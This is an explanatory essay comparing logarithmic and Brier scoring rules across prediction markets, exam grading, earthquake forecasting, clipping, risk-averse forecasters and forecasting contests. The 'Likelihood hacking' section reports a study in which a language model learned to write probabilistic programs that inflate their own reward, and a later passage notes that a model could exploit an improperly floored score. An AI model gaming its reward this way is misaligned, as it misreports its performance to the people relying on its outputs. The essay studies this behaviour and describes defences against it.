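Other strictly proper rules can also run markets, and *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) proves that any well-behaved one has an equivalent cost function. The logarithmic rule is special in how it treats conditional bets. Suppose a trader bets that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday, with the bet cancelled if Monday is dry. She is not betting on Monday's weather, so her bet should not change the market's probability of rain on Monday. Hanson proves that it never does under the logarithmic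 rule, and that no other rule guarantees this when there are three or more outcomes.

This follows from locality, because a trader's profit if outcome $i$ occurs is $b\ln(p_i/m_i)$, which is zero only if she has left that outcome's probability unchanged. Her conditional bet makes zero profit if Monday is dry, so the probability of a dry Monday does not change. Suppose the market gives 0.25 to rain on both days, 0.25 to rain on Monday only, and 0.5 to a dry Monday. The trader wants to raise the probability of rain on Tuesday, given rain on Monday, to 0.8. Under the logarithmic rule, her bet moves the market to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Under the Brier score, the same bet moves it to about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.53, so the probability of rain on Monday falls from 0.5 to 0.47 even though she was not betting on whether it would rain on Monday.

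Hanson also shows that the bet doesn't change the probability of any other event given how Monday and Tuesday turned out. Specialists can therefore correct the part of a large forecast they understand without changing the rest. The sponsor's maximum expected payment is $b$ times the entropy of the starting forecast, and the entropy of a joint forecast is never more than the sum of the entropies of its parts. Covering every combination of events thus costs the sponsor no more than covering the events separately. In the worst case, however, updating all those probabilities can take an impractical amount of computation.

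### Is locality a virtue?

Like the logarithmic rule, the Brier and spherical rules are strictly proper, so we can't decide whether a score should ignore the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen just by asking whether it rewards honest reports. The dispute over this is mainly about how to compare forecasters once the outcomes are known.

One argument for locality comes from Bayes' theorem. Suppose an observer is unsure which of two forecasters has the right model. After seeing the outcome, she should multiply her odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that outcome. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their logarithmic scores. McCutcheon, who cites Bernardo for this connection, thinks it plausible that one forecast should count as more accurate than another exactly when the evidence supports it more strongly, which only a local rule can guarantee.

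He regards a second argument as harder to answer. Someone tosses a possibly biased coin and rolls a possibly biased die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives the die a 1/3 chance of landing on six, and Beatrice gives it 1/2. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy's is larger because of her opinion about the die, which nobody rolled.

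The choice of scoring rule can also affect fairness in exams. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, studied five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers per question. Under the Brier score, a student who puts 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on one wrong answer does worse than one who puts 0.52 on the right answer and 0.16 on each of the others. Such reversals would have occurred on all 15 questions in every year if the course had used the Brier or spherical score. On one question, the largest reversal under the Brier score would have involved 28% of the class. The choice of rule mattered much less over a whole exam, where the rankings under the Brier and logarithmic scores had a correlation of 0.991.

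Critics of locality think a forecast's accuracy also depends on the probabilities it gave to outcomes that did not occur. The philosopher James Joyce proposed in 1998 that if two different forecasts are equally accurate, their midpoint must be more accurate than either. When the first outcome occurs, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) would have to score better than both (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), whereas the logarithmic rule scores all three the same. Joyce's reason was that a random nudge to someone's beliefs is as likely to move her away from the truth as towards it, and should count as a risk. McCutcheon accepts this for two outcomes, where the logarithmic rule already meets the requirement. He replies that with three outcomes, a nudge that doesn't change the probability of the true outcome moves her neither towards the truth nor away from it. Joyce later treated the requirement as optional.

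Reinhard Selten, an economist, objected in 1998 to the asymmetry of the KL divergence. If one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, he argued, the wrong one should lose the same amount in either case. Together with three axioms that the logarithmic rule also satisfies, this requirement leaves only the Brier score. (Selten also thought the logarithmic rule too sensitive to very small probabilities, a matter for the next section.)

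McCutcheon answers with an example about additivity. Ann gives 1/2 to an event with a true probability of 1/4, and Ben gives 1/4 to an independent event with a true probability of 1/2. Their Brier regrets are equal, as Selten wanted. But if each adds a perfectly accurate forecast of the other's event, and the Brier score covers the four combinations of the two events, Ben's regret is 0.078 and Ann's is 0.063. Under the logarithmic rule, the extra forecasts add nothing to either regret. This reply is strong for anyone who needs scores to agree across different ways of dividing up a problem, but weaker for someone who will only ever score one fixed list of outcomes.

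Another complaint is that the logarithmic score gives no credit for near misses. Suppose heavy snow falls, and two forecasters had both given it 0.3. One gave 0.5 to light snow and 0.2 to no snow, and the other reversed those two probabilities. Most people would prefer the first forecast because it leaned towards snow, but the logarithmic score is the same for both. The Brier score is also the same, because it uses all the probabilities but doesn't take the order of the outcomes into account. Rules that compare cumulative probabilities, such as the ranked probability score, do distinguish between the two forecasts. Where being close has practical value, this seems the best reason to give up locality.

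### The probabilities must sum to one

Because the logarithmic rule is local, it rewards honest reports only if something outside the rule requires the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a forecaster could give 0.9 to rain and 0.9 to no rain. She would score ln 0.9, or −0.105, whatever happened, while an honest forecaster who believed 0.5 would score −0.693. The logarithmic rule doesn't penalize her because it uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The many-outcome Brier formula uses both probabilities and gives her a penalty of 0.82, against 0.50 for the honest forecast.

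Pettigrew (2020), in *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, points out that giving every outcome a probability of 1 beats all other reports under the ordinary logarithmic score. This matters to philosophers who want to explain why beliefs should obey the laws of probability. With the Brier score, they can argue that any set of beliefs that breaks those laws is less accurate, whatever happens, than some set that obeys them. They can't argue this with the ordinary logarithmic score, because it works only if the beliefs already obey the laws.

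Pettigrew recommends a repaired version, the enhanced log score. Up to a constant, it subtracts the total of the stated probabilities:

$$\ln p_i - \sum_j p_j$$

The probabilities in an ordinary forecast total 1, so the only change is that every score drops by 1. The forecaster who said 0.9 twice now gets −1.905, and the honest forecaster gets −1.693. Another repair, which Hanson mentions, divides each stated probability by the total before taking the logarithm. Either way, the score now depends on all the stated probabilities. Dawid and colleagues note that, trivial cases aside, no proper rule can be unaffected by the overall scale of the stated numbers and also depend only on the number given to the actual outcome. But a proper rule can be unaffected by the scale if it also uses the numbers given to a few neighbouring outcomes. For a count, such as the number of times a fish is caught,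 it can use just the ratios between the probability of the observed count and the probabilities of the counts one above and one below. Such rules are useful for models whose probabilities are hard to add up.

### Likelihood hacking

People who fill in a forecasting form can seldom break this condition, because the form can check the total. An AI system that writes its own statistical model may be able to. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, studied language models that write probabilistic programs, which is code that describes how data might have arisen. A natural reward for such a program is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data. But the program computes that probability, and common programming tools do not check that its probabilities for all possible datasets sum to 1. The researchers define likelihood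 hacking as writing a program whose probabilities do not sum to 1.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Each dataset had three yes-or-no values, so only eight datasets were possible and the researchers could estimate the total for any program. They ran the training twice, for 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step. In both runs, one of the eight programs they checked at step 5 already failed the test.

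A probability cannot exceed 1, so no valid program can score above zero on such data. Some programs nevertheless scored between 7 and the cap of 20. Only 64 of 17,522 working programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other scored above zero, but the runs were short, and a reward that large pushes the model strongly towards whatever produced it.

The proposed remedy is a restricted programming language. A program must use each data point exactly once as an observation, may use only distributions that sum to 1, and may not adjust its own score in any other way. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every program in this language gives probabilities that sum to 1 over all possible datasets. Each data point contributes one conditional probability, and by the chain rule the product of these is a proper joint probability. This restores the usual guarantee that the program with the highest expected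 score is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data.

The researchers also built checkers for two widely used tools, PyMC and Stan. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 of the hacking programs they had collected and accepted an honest one. This was a modest test, because the 20 came from the highest-scoring programs and most relied on the same kind of trick. The researchers concede that no checker for PyMC can be complete, since a Python program can alter itself while it runs. Stan's stricter syntax allows firmer guarantees, but the checker accepts only a restricted version of the language. Of 1,163 Stan models they gathered from the web and from published collections, 62% fitted this restricted language with little or no change. They project that 79.5% would fit if model writers replaced priors that do not sum to 1 and the language gained a built-in way to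 mix distributions.

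## How the logarithmic and Brier rules treat confident mistakes

The logarithmic and Brier rules penalize confident mistakes very differently. The table shows each rule's penalty when an event happens, based on the probability the forecaster gave it. The Brier figures use the yes-or-no version of the rule.

| Probability given to the event | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
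| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.810 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.998 |
| 0 | ∞ | 1 |

If an event happens, the forecaster's log loss rises by ln 10, or about 2.303, each time she divides the probability she gave it by ten. The loss has no upper limit because she can keep dividing. Her Brier score cannot exceed 1 because no report can be further from the outcome than 0. A report of 0.01 already scores about 0.98, and lowering it to 0 adds only 0.02.

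The two rules differ in how sure a forecaster should be before she makes a bolder claim. Suppose she is choosing between reporting 0.99 and 0.9999. Under the logarithmic rule, the higher report improves her score by 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by 4.6 if it doesn't, so she should choose it only if she believes the event's probability is above 0.998. Under the Brier rule, the higher report improves her score by 0.0001 or worsens it by 0.0197, so she should choose it if she believes the probability is above 0.995.

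### A ranking that reverses

On a single yes-or-no question, the two rules always rank forecasters in the same order, as Bickel notes, because whoever gave the actual outcome more probability scores better under both. Over many questions the two rankings can differ, because the rules give different weights to a miss relative to a hit.

For example, suppose that 99 out of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gave every event a probability of 0.9999, and forecaster B gave every event 0.95. The table also includes forecaster C, who gave every event 0.99.

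| | A (0.9999) | B (0.95) | C (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss from 99 hits | 0.01 | 5.08 | 0.99 |
| Log loss from the miss | 9.21 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| Total log loss | 9.22 | 8.07 | 5.60 |
| Brier score from 99 hits | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Brier score from the miss | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Total Brier score | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.99 |

C scores best under both rules because her report matches the frequency, but B beats A on log loss and A beats B on the Brier score. A's report was off by 0.0099 and B's by 0.04, so A was closer in absolute terms. But A gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that the event would not occur, when it failed to occur 1 time in 100. That probability was too low by a factor of 100, while B's was too high by a factor of five.

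If the events keep happening 99% of the time, the two rules will keep ranking A and B in opposite orders, however many questions A and B answer. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and conclude that the rule has to suit the application.

The logarithmic rule also penalizes errors of the same size differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) compares forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, and finds that the more cautious one gets the better expected logarithmic score. If an event happens 90% of the time, reports of 0.95 and 0.85 each have an expected Brier loss 0.0025 higher than a report of 0.9, but their expected logarithmic losses are higher by 0.021 and 0.011 respectively. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 still gets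 the best expected score by reporting it.

### The dispute over small probabilities

The logarithmic rule, which Good proposed in 1952, still has defenders among people who verify forecasts. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. He imagines an event with a probability of 1/10 and two forecasters, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1/4. Most people would call the first forecast a disaster and the second a fair attempt, yet the first has the better expected Brier score, by 1/80. The same happens when the probability is 1/1000 and the forecasts are 0 and 1/400. In general, a report of 0 beats any report of more than twice the true probability, because its difference from the true probability is smaller.

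Jewson admits that this is an appeal to intuition and that nobody can prove a proper score wrong mathematically. He also overstates his case in claiming that the likelihood, whose logarithm is the total logarithmic score, favours the forecast of 1/4 in every sample. A forecaster who says 0 has a perfect logarithmic score until the event first happens. If the event has a probability of 1/1000 in each trial, there is a 61% chance that it will not happen in 500 trials, in which case she will outscore everyone who answered honestly over those trials.

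Selten (1998) makes the best-known case for the Brier (quadratic) rule in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. He wanted to compare probabilistic theories with experimental results, and he required a strictly proper rule whose scores stay the same when options are reordered or an impossible one is added. The logarithmic rule meets these three requirements but fails his fourth, the symmetric regret that McCutcheon disputed.

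Selten's other complaint was that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive when probabilities are near zero. Suppose a theory of how people play a game gives probability 0 to a move that one player in 10,000 makes by accident. The theory's probabilities are almost exactly right, and its Brier regret is tiny. But the first time a player makes that move, the theory gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which is worse than the score of a theory that gives every move the same probability.

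Jewson answers that a probability of zero is a very strong statement, which a single occurrence refutes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares the infinite penalty to the ruin of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Bayes' theorem supports them, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. This seems a good reply to anyone who means their zeros literally, but it is less convincing for a theorist who deliberately left the accidents out of a simple model.

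The objection is also weaker than it looks when the reported probability is tiny but not zero. If the game theorist had given the accidental move a probability of one in a billion, the theory would receive a penalty of 20.7 when the move occurred, but this would happen only once in 10,000 games. Its expected regret would be about 0.001 per game. The remaining objection is mostly that these rare, large penalties make scores noisy.

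Earlier in the same debate, according to Bickel, Friedman proposed in 1979 that a good rule should also encourage reports close to the forecaster's belief, as measured by some distance. He proved that the Brier and spherical rules do this and conjectured that the logarithmic rule does not. Nau replied in 1985 that the requirement adds only a kind of transitivity between distributions, which is hard to justify.

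### Rare and severe events

The problem is extreme in seismology, because most places have no large earthquake in most years. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), Serafini, Naylor and colleagues examine an event with a probability of 0.001, which they chose to resemble the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the one in 2009. They observe that the Brier score depends on the difference between forecasts, while the logarithmic score depends on their ratio. The next table shows the total expected regret over a million forecasts for each of four wrong reports.

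| Report, when the probability is 0.001 | Logarithmic regret | Brier regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1,403 | 0.81 |
| 0.0025 | 585 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 6,738 | 81.00 |

The Brier score ranks both of the reports that are too low above both of those that are too high, whereas the logarithmic rule ranks 0.0025 first and 0 last. The logarithmic rule penalises a report ten times too high almost five times as much as one ten times too low, and the Brier score penalises it a hundred times as much. The logarithmic rule therefore treats the two errors less unequally, and it becomes severe on understatement only as the report gets very close to zero.

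Which ranking is more useful depends on the cost of precautions. Suppose a town can spend 1 to avoid a loss of 10,000. It should act whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.0001. If the true probability is 0.001, doing nothing costs the town 10 on average. The town would rightly act on a forecast of 0.0025, but would do nothing on a forecast of 0. If the precaution costs 20, the threshold rises to 0.002, and acting on the forecast of 0.0025 would be a mistake. Precautions against catastrophe are often cheap compared with the catastrophe, so the threshold for acting is low. The logarithmic rule gives heavy weight to such low thresholds, which makes it the better choice for most rare and severe events. Serafini and colleagues similarly suggest the logarithmic score for alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

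Neither rule depends on how much harm an event does. A forecaster who gave 0.001 to an earthquake that happened gets the same penalty as one who gave 0.001 to rain that fell. The organiser can give earthquake questions more weight, or choose a rule that treats an earthquake differently from its absence. MacKay describes one that gives a score of $1-p$ if there is no earthquake and $1-p+\ln p$ if there is. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ expects a score of $1-p+q\ln p$, which is highest at $p=q$, so the rule is strictly proper. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by almost 0.1 if there is no earthquake. If there is one, the logarithmic term subtracts 2.3 instead of 13.8.

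Studies differ in which score they use. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses the logarithmic score because it is more sensitive than the Brier score to probabilities near 0 and 1 and matches the loss used to train the networks. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) reports both scores. Reporting both takes little extra work and provides a useful check. If the two scores rank the models differently, extreme probabilities are the first place to look for the reason.

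### Clipping

Many organisers want to use the logarithmic rule without its infinite penalties. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) points out that banning reports of exactly 0 and 1 does little, because a forecaster can still report a probability of 0.0000001 and lose an enormous number of points if the event happens.

A sounder method is to clip each report before scoring it. The evaluator chooses a small probability $\varepsilon$, raises every report below $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, lowers every report above $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$, and applies the logarithmic rule to the result. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the largest possible penalty is 6.908.

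Clipping leaves the rule proper, because the expected score falls steadily as the scored probability moves away from the forecaster's belief. If she believes the probability is 0.0002 and reports below 0.001 are scored as 0.001, her best expected score comes from any report between 0 and 0.001, including 0.0002. The rule is therefore no longer strictly proper for beliefs beyond the limit, and she has no incentive to distinguish a risk of one in 5,000 from one in a billion.

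A tempting shortcut is to leave the report alone and put a floor under the penalty. The score is then $\ln\max(p,\varepsilon)$ if the event happens and $\ln\max(1-p,\varepsilon)$ if it does not. This makes the rule improper. A forecaster who says 0 gets $\ln\varepsilon$ if the event happens and $\ln 1 = 0$ if it does not, so her expected score is

$$q\ln\varepsilon$$

An honest report of a belief $q$ above the floor has the expected score

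$$q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

Saying 0 is better when the first expression is larger, which rearranges to

$$\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon} \;<\; -\frac{1-q}{q}\,\ln(1-q)$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so the right-hand side is close to 1 and the condition becomes $q < 2.718\,\varepsilon$, where 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. If her belief is below $\varepsilon$, reporting it honestly is also worse than reporting 0, because she gets the same floor score if the event happens and $\ln(1-q)$ instead of 0 if it doesn't. So anyone whose belief is below about $2.7\varepsilon$ can raise their expected score by reporting 0, and by symmetry anyone whose belief is above about $1-2.7\varepsilon$ can do so by reporting 1.

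With a floor of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.002 expects a score of −0.01443 from reporting 0.002 and a better score, −0.01382, from reporting 0. At a belief of 0.003, the honest report is better again, with an expected score of −0.02042 compared with −0.02072 for reporting 0. This problem arises whenever stated probabilities can total more than 1. Here, a report of 0 is scored as a probability of $\varepsilon$ if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't. The gain from misreporting is never more than about $\varepsilon$ per question. Few people would notice it, but a language model that trains on the floored score over many thousands of questions could learn to exploit it.

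Even proper clipping can change who wins. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, A's total log loss in the earlier contest drops from 9.22 to 7.01 while B's stays at 8.07, so A wins instead of B. The limits are part of the scoring rule, so the organiser should publish them before forecasters submit their forecasts.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a forecaster has an average log loss of 0.40 over 1,000 questions, and on the next question she gives one chance in a million to an event that then happens. Her log loss on that question is 13.8, about as much as on 35 of her ordinary questions combined, and it raises her average to 0.413. One miss can raise an average Brier score over 1,000 questions by at most 0.001. If she had given the event a probability of 0, her average log loss would be infinite, and no later forecast could lower it. MacKay's mathematics department at the University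 of York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and some players finished with a score of minus infinity after it switched from the Brier to the logarithmic score.

Greenberg, who helped build an app for training people's calibration, thinks that with outliers like these, judging anyone's skill takes many more predictions. He also suspects, though he acknowledges this is speculation, that a few huge losses would scare beginners away from confident answers. We can check the first claim with a calculation.

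Let $\mu$ be the average gap between two forecasters' scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap on a single question. Over $N$ independent questions the average gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The worse forecaster's chance of being ahead falls to about 2% when $\mu$ is twice that figure, which requires

$$N = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

MacKay works through an example using the Brier score in which every event has a probability of 0.5, one forecaster knows this, and her rival's reports are off by 0.1. The rival still has a 16% chance of winning after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. The table shows the same calculation for both rules and adds two cases near certainty.

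| True probability, which one forecaster reports | Her rival reports | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 400 | 395 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 99 | 176 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1,616 | 644 |

Greenberg is right that the logarithmic rule needs more questions than the Brier rule to show that an underconfident rival's 0.95 is too low, but wrong about the overconfident rival, because the logarithmic rule needs far fewer questions to show that 0.9999 is too high. The rules hardly differ in the middle of the range. The formula assumes a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when only a few misses are likely. With 99 questions and a rival who says 0.95, the true chance of the wrong result is closer to 8% than 2%.

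Comparing forecasts of rare events requires far more data. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 forecasts of an event with a probability of 0.001, so about ten events will happen. One forecaster says 0.001 and the other says a third of that. They declare a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. The logarithmic score identifies the right forecaster 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%, and almost all the remaining cases are inconclusive. When the lower forecast is the true one, both scores identify it only about 15% of the time. By the formula above, the first comparison would need about 26,000 forecasts under the logarithmic rule and 36,000 under the Brier score.

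In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also gives a test that doesn't need them. If two forecasters' reports typically differ by $\delta$, the difference between their average Brier scores over $N$ questions has a standard deviation of at most $\delta/\sqrt N$. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, a gap of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, is unlikely to be luck. For the logarithmic score, the corresponding limit is half the typical difference in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divided by $\sqrt N$. Log odds have no upper bound, so the comparison can be very noisy when the forecasters differ on probabilities near 0 or 1, unless the organiser clips their reports.

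MacKay won the York tournament for the 2010 World Cup, which had 64 matches, by 0.002. He estimates that confidence would require a margin of about 0.02, and concludes that he was probably lucky. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing such calculations before results arrive, while the organisers can still add questions.

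## When a proper rule stops rewarding the truth

The proof that the logarithmic rule rewards honesty assumed a forecaster who wants only the highest expected score and whose report cannot change the event. In practice many people dislike risk, many contests pay only the winner, and some forecasts alter what they predict. (Outcomes that nobody can verify, and the peer-prediction methods meant for them, come up with the judges of AI systems in a later section.)

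### Forecasters who dislike risk

Suppose a client pays a forecaster $100 minus $100 times her Brier penalty, and the forecaster believes the event has probability 0.8. If she is risk-neutral, she cares about the average payment. If she is risk-averse, each extra dollar matters less to her as the payment grows, so she may care about something like the average square root of the payment.

| She believes 0.8 and says | Paid if it happens | Paid if it does not | Average payment | Average square root |
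|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $84 | $64 | $80 | 8.93 |
| 0.7 | $91 | $51 | $83 | 9.06 |
| 0.8 | $96 | $36 | $84 | 9.04 |
| 0.9 | $99 | $19 | $83 | 8.83 |

The forecaster's average payment is highest when she reports honestly, but the average square root of the payment is higher at a report of 0.7 than at the honest report, and it peaks at about 0.74. By lowering her report, she gives up a little money in the likely case and gains more in the unlikely one, where she needs it more.

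The same thing happens under the logarithmic rule. Let $u$ be the value she puts on money, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be her payments if the event does and does not happen. For any smooth proper rule, her best report $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{u'(w_1)}{u'(w_0)}$$

The last fraction compares the value of an extra dollar in the two cases. Under the logarithmic and Brier rules, a report above 0.5 makes $w_1$ larger than $w_0$. For a risk-averse person, the fraction is then below 1, so her stated odds are lower than the odds she believes. The effect reverses below 0.5, so her report is always closer to 0.5 than the probability she believes.

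Her report has a closed form under one common model of risk aversion, $u(w) = -e^{-aw}$, in which her wealth does not affect her attitude to a given gamble. If the payment is a fixed sum plus $b\ln p$, her stated odds are her believed odds raised to the power $1/(1+ab)$. When $ab = 1$, she reports the square root of her odds, so a belief of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes a report of 0.67, and a belief of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Lowering $b$ brings her report closer to her belief. At $ab = 0.1$ she reports 0.78 instead of 0.8, but the smaller payments also give her less reason to work hard on the forecast.

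### Payment in lottery tickets

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, make risk attitude irrelevant without reducing the stakes. The forecaster can win a single fixed prize, and her score sets her chance of winning it. The client draws a random number and pays the prize if the forecaster's penalty is smaller than that number. With the Brier penalty and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a report of 0.8 gives her a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not.

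Only two payments are now possible, so the value she expects is

$$u(\text{no prize}) + \big[u(\text{prize}) - u(\text{no prize})\big] \times \text{chance of winning}$$

This is linear in the chance of winning, whatever the shape of $u$. Anyone who prefers the prize to no prize should therefore maximise her overall chance of winning. If she believes the probability is 0.8, she does that by reporting 0.8, which gives her an 84% chance of the prize.

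Chances have to lie between 0 and 1, so this method needs a bounded score. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, and however much the client scales it down, some very low report would require a negative chance. Clipping reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 solves this problem. The client can then set the chance of winning at $1 + (\ln p)/6.908$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If she says 0.8, she gets a 97% chance when the event happens and a 77% chance when it doesn't. But fitting the whole logarithmic scale between 0 and 1 weakens her incentive to be honest. If she believes 0.8, saying 0.7 lowers her overall chance of winning by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the Brier version.

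### How people respond to the incentives

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people report honestly under the lottery method, which had become the preferred method in experimental economics. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned the chance that the red one had been selected (for example, 8 in 10), and stated how likely it was that the selected urn was red. The prize was $8. Since the correct answer was on the screen, the researchers could count any other answer as a false report.

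All students heard that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they knew.

| Further information | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description of the lottery | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
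| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Exact information about the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports and changed their direction. When the stated chance was not 0.5, students with full information moved their report towards the centre in 28.3% of cases, against 5.8% for students without it. Another group of students saw their winning chances only after each round. They gave false reports 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two.

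Risk aversion, the traditional explanation for reports that drift towards 0.5, should not matter under this method, and the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Some students seem to have hedged between the two urns. A person who believes 0.99 but reports 0.89 raises her chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%, and lowers it in the likely case only from 99.99% to 98.79%. One student mostly reported 50–50 because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning with either urn. The calculator showed that such hedging lowers the overall chance of winning, and it removed the drift towards the centre but not all of the extra errors. When the researchers offered the same pairs of chances as a plain choice, without asking for a belief, a large majority still failed to pick the best pair.

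Healy and Kagel fairly object that asking people for a number they have just read is odd, and that a wrong answer may reflect distrust or confusion. That could account for the roughly 20% of reports that were false in the group without figures. It explains the difference between groups less well, because every group answered the same question. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* re-analysed the original data and found the same bias, which checks the calculations but adds no new participants.

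The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people estimate their own chance of winning a tournament. When participants saw no figures on the incentives, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well, but the gap fell to 4 points and was not statistically significant when participants saw the figures.

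Ordinary Brier payments in money had a similar problem in an online version of the urn task, where information raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% when the stated chance was not 0.5. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a study in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such methods online with plain, unpaid questions, and reports that the theoretically sound methods did not always produce better data. It is probably most practical to tell people truthfully that honesty pays best and to describe the lottery in words. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the figures, because the students who reported most accurately were then relying on trust rather than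 on the incentives.

### Winner-take-all contests

A proper rule also stops rewarding honesty when forecasters are rewarded only for beating each other's scores. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and her rival believes 0.9. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. This lowers her expected logarithmic score by 0.14, but only winning is rewarded. The Brier score would create the same incentive because it would pick the same winner.

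In 2007 Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled a contest between two forecasters who each want both a good score and a bonus for coming first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues summarise the result in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), writing that the more the forecasters care about rank, the more they typically want to exaggerate. The paper also describes the case of Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

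As a tournament gets more questions, luck matters less and exaggerating helps less. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question tournament against a varied field of 30. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The true gains may be slightly smaller, because each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments and Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many distortions. When they simulated distorting a single forecast, the incentive to do so had shrunk greatly by about ten questions.

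Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly best. Such a formula has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some change in her report must leave the result as it was. They therefore draw the winner by lottery. With $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

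$$f_i = \frac1n + \frac1n\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

where $R_i$ is her score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance, which rises if she beats the average of the others and falls if she does not. She cannot affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score. (Dividing each score by the total of all scores would not work, because the total depends on the outcome and would distort the incentive.)

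In the two-person contest above, with Brier scores, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95. Exaggerating no longer improves her chance, but the better forecaster has hardly any advantage. With $n$ forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed $2/n$, which is small in a large field. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues instead hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and forecasters believe that the outcome of one event gives no information about the others, honest reporting is still best and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

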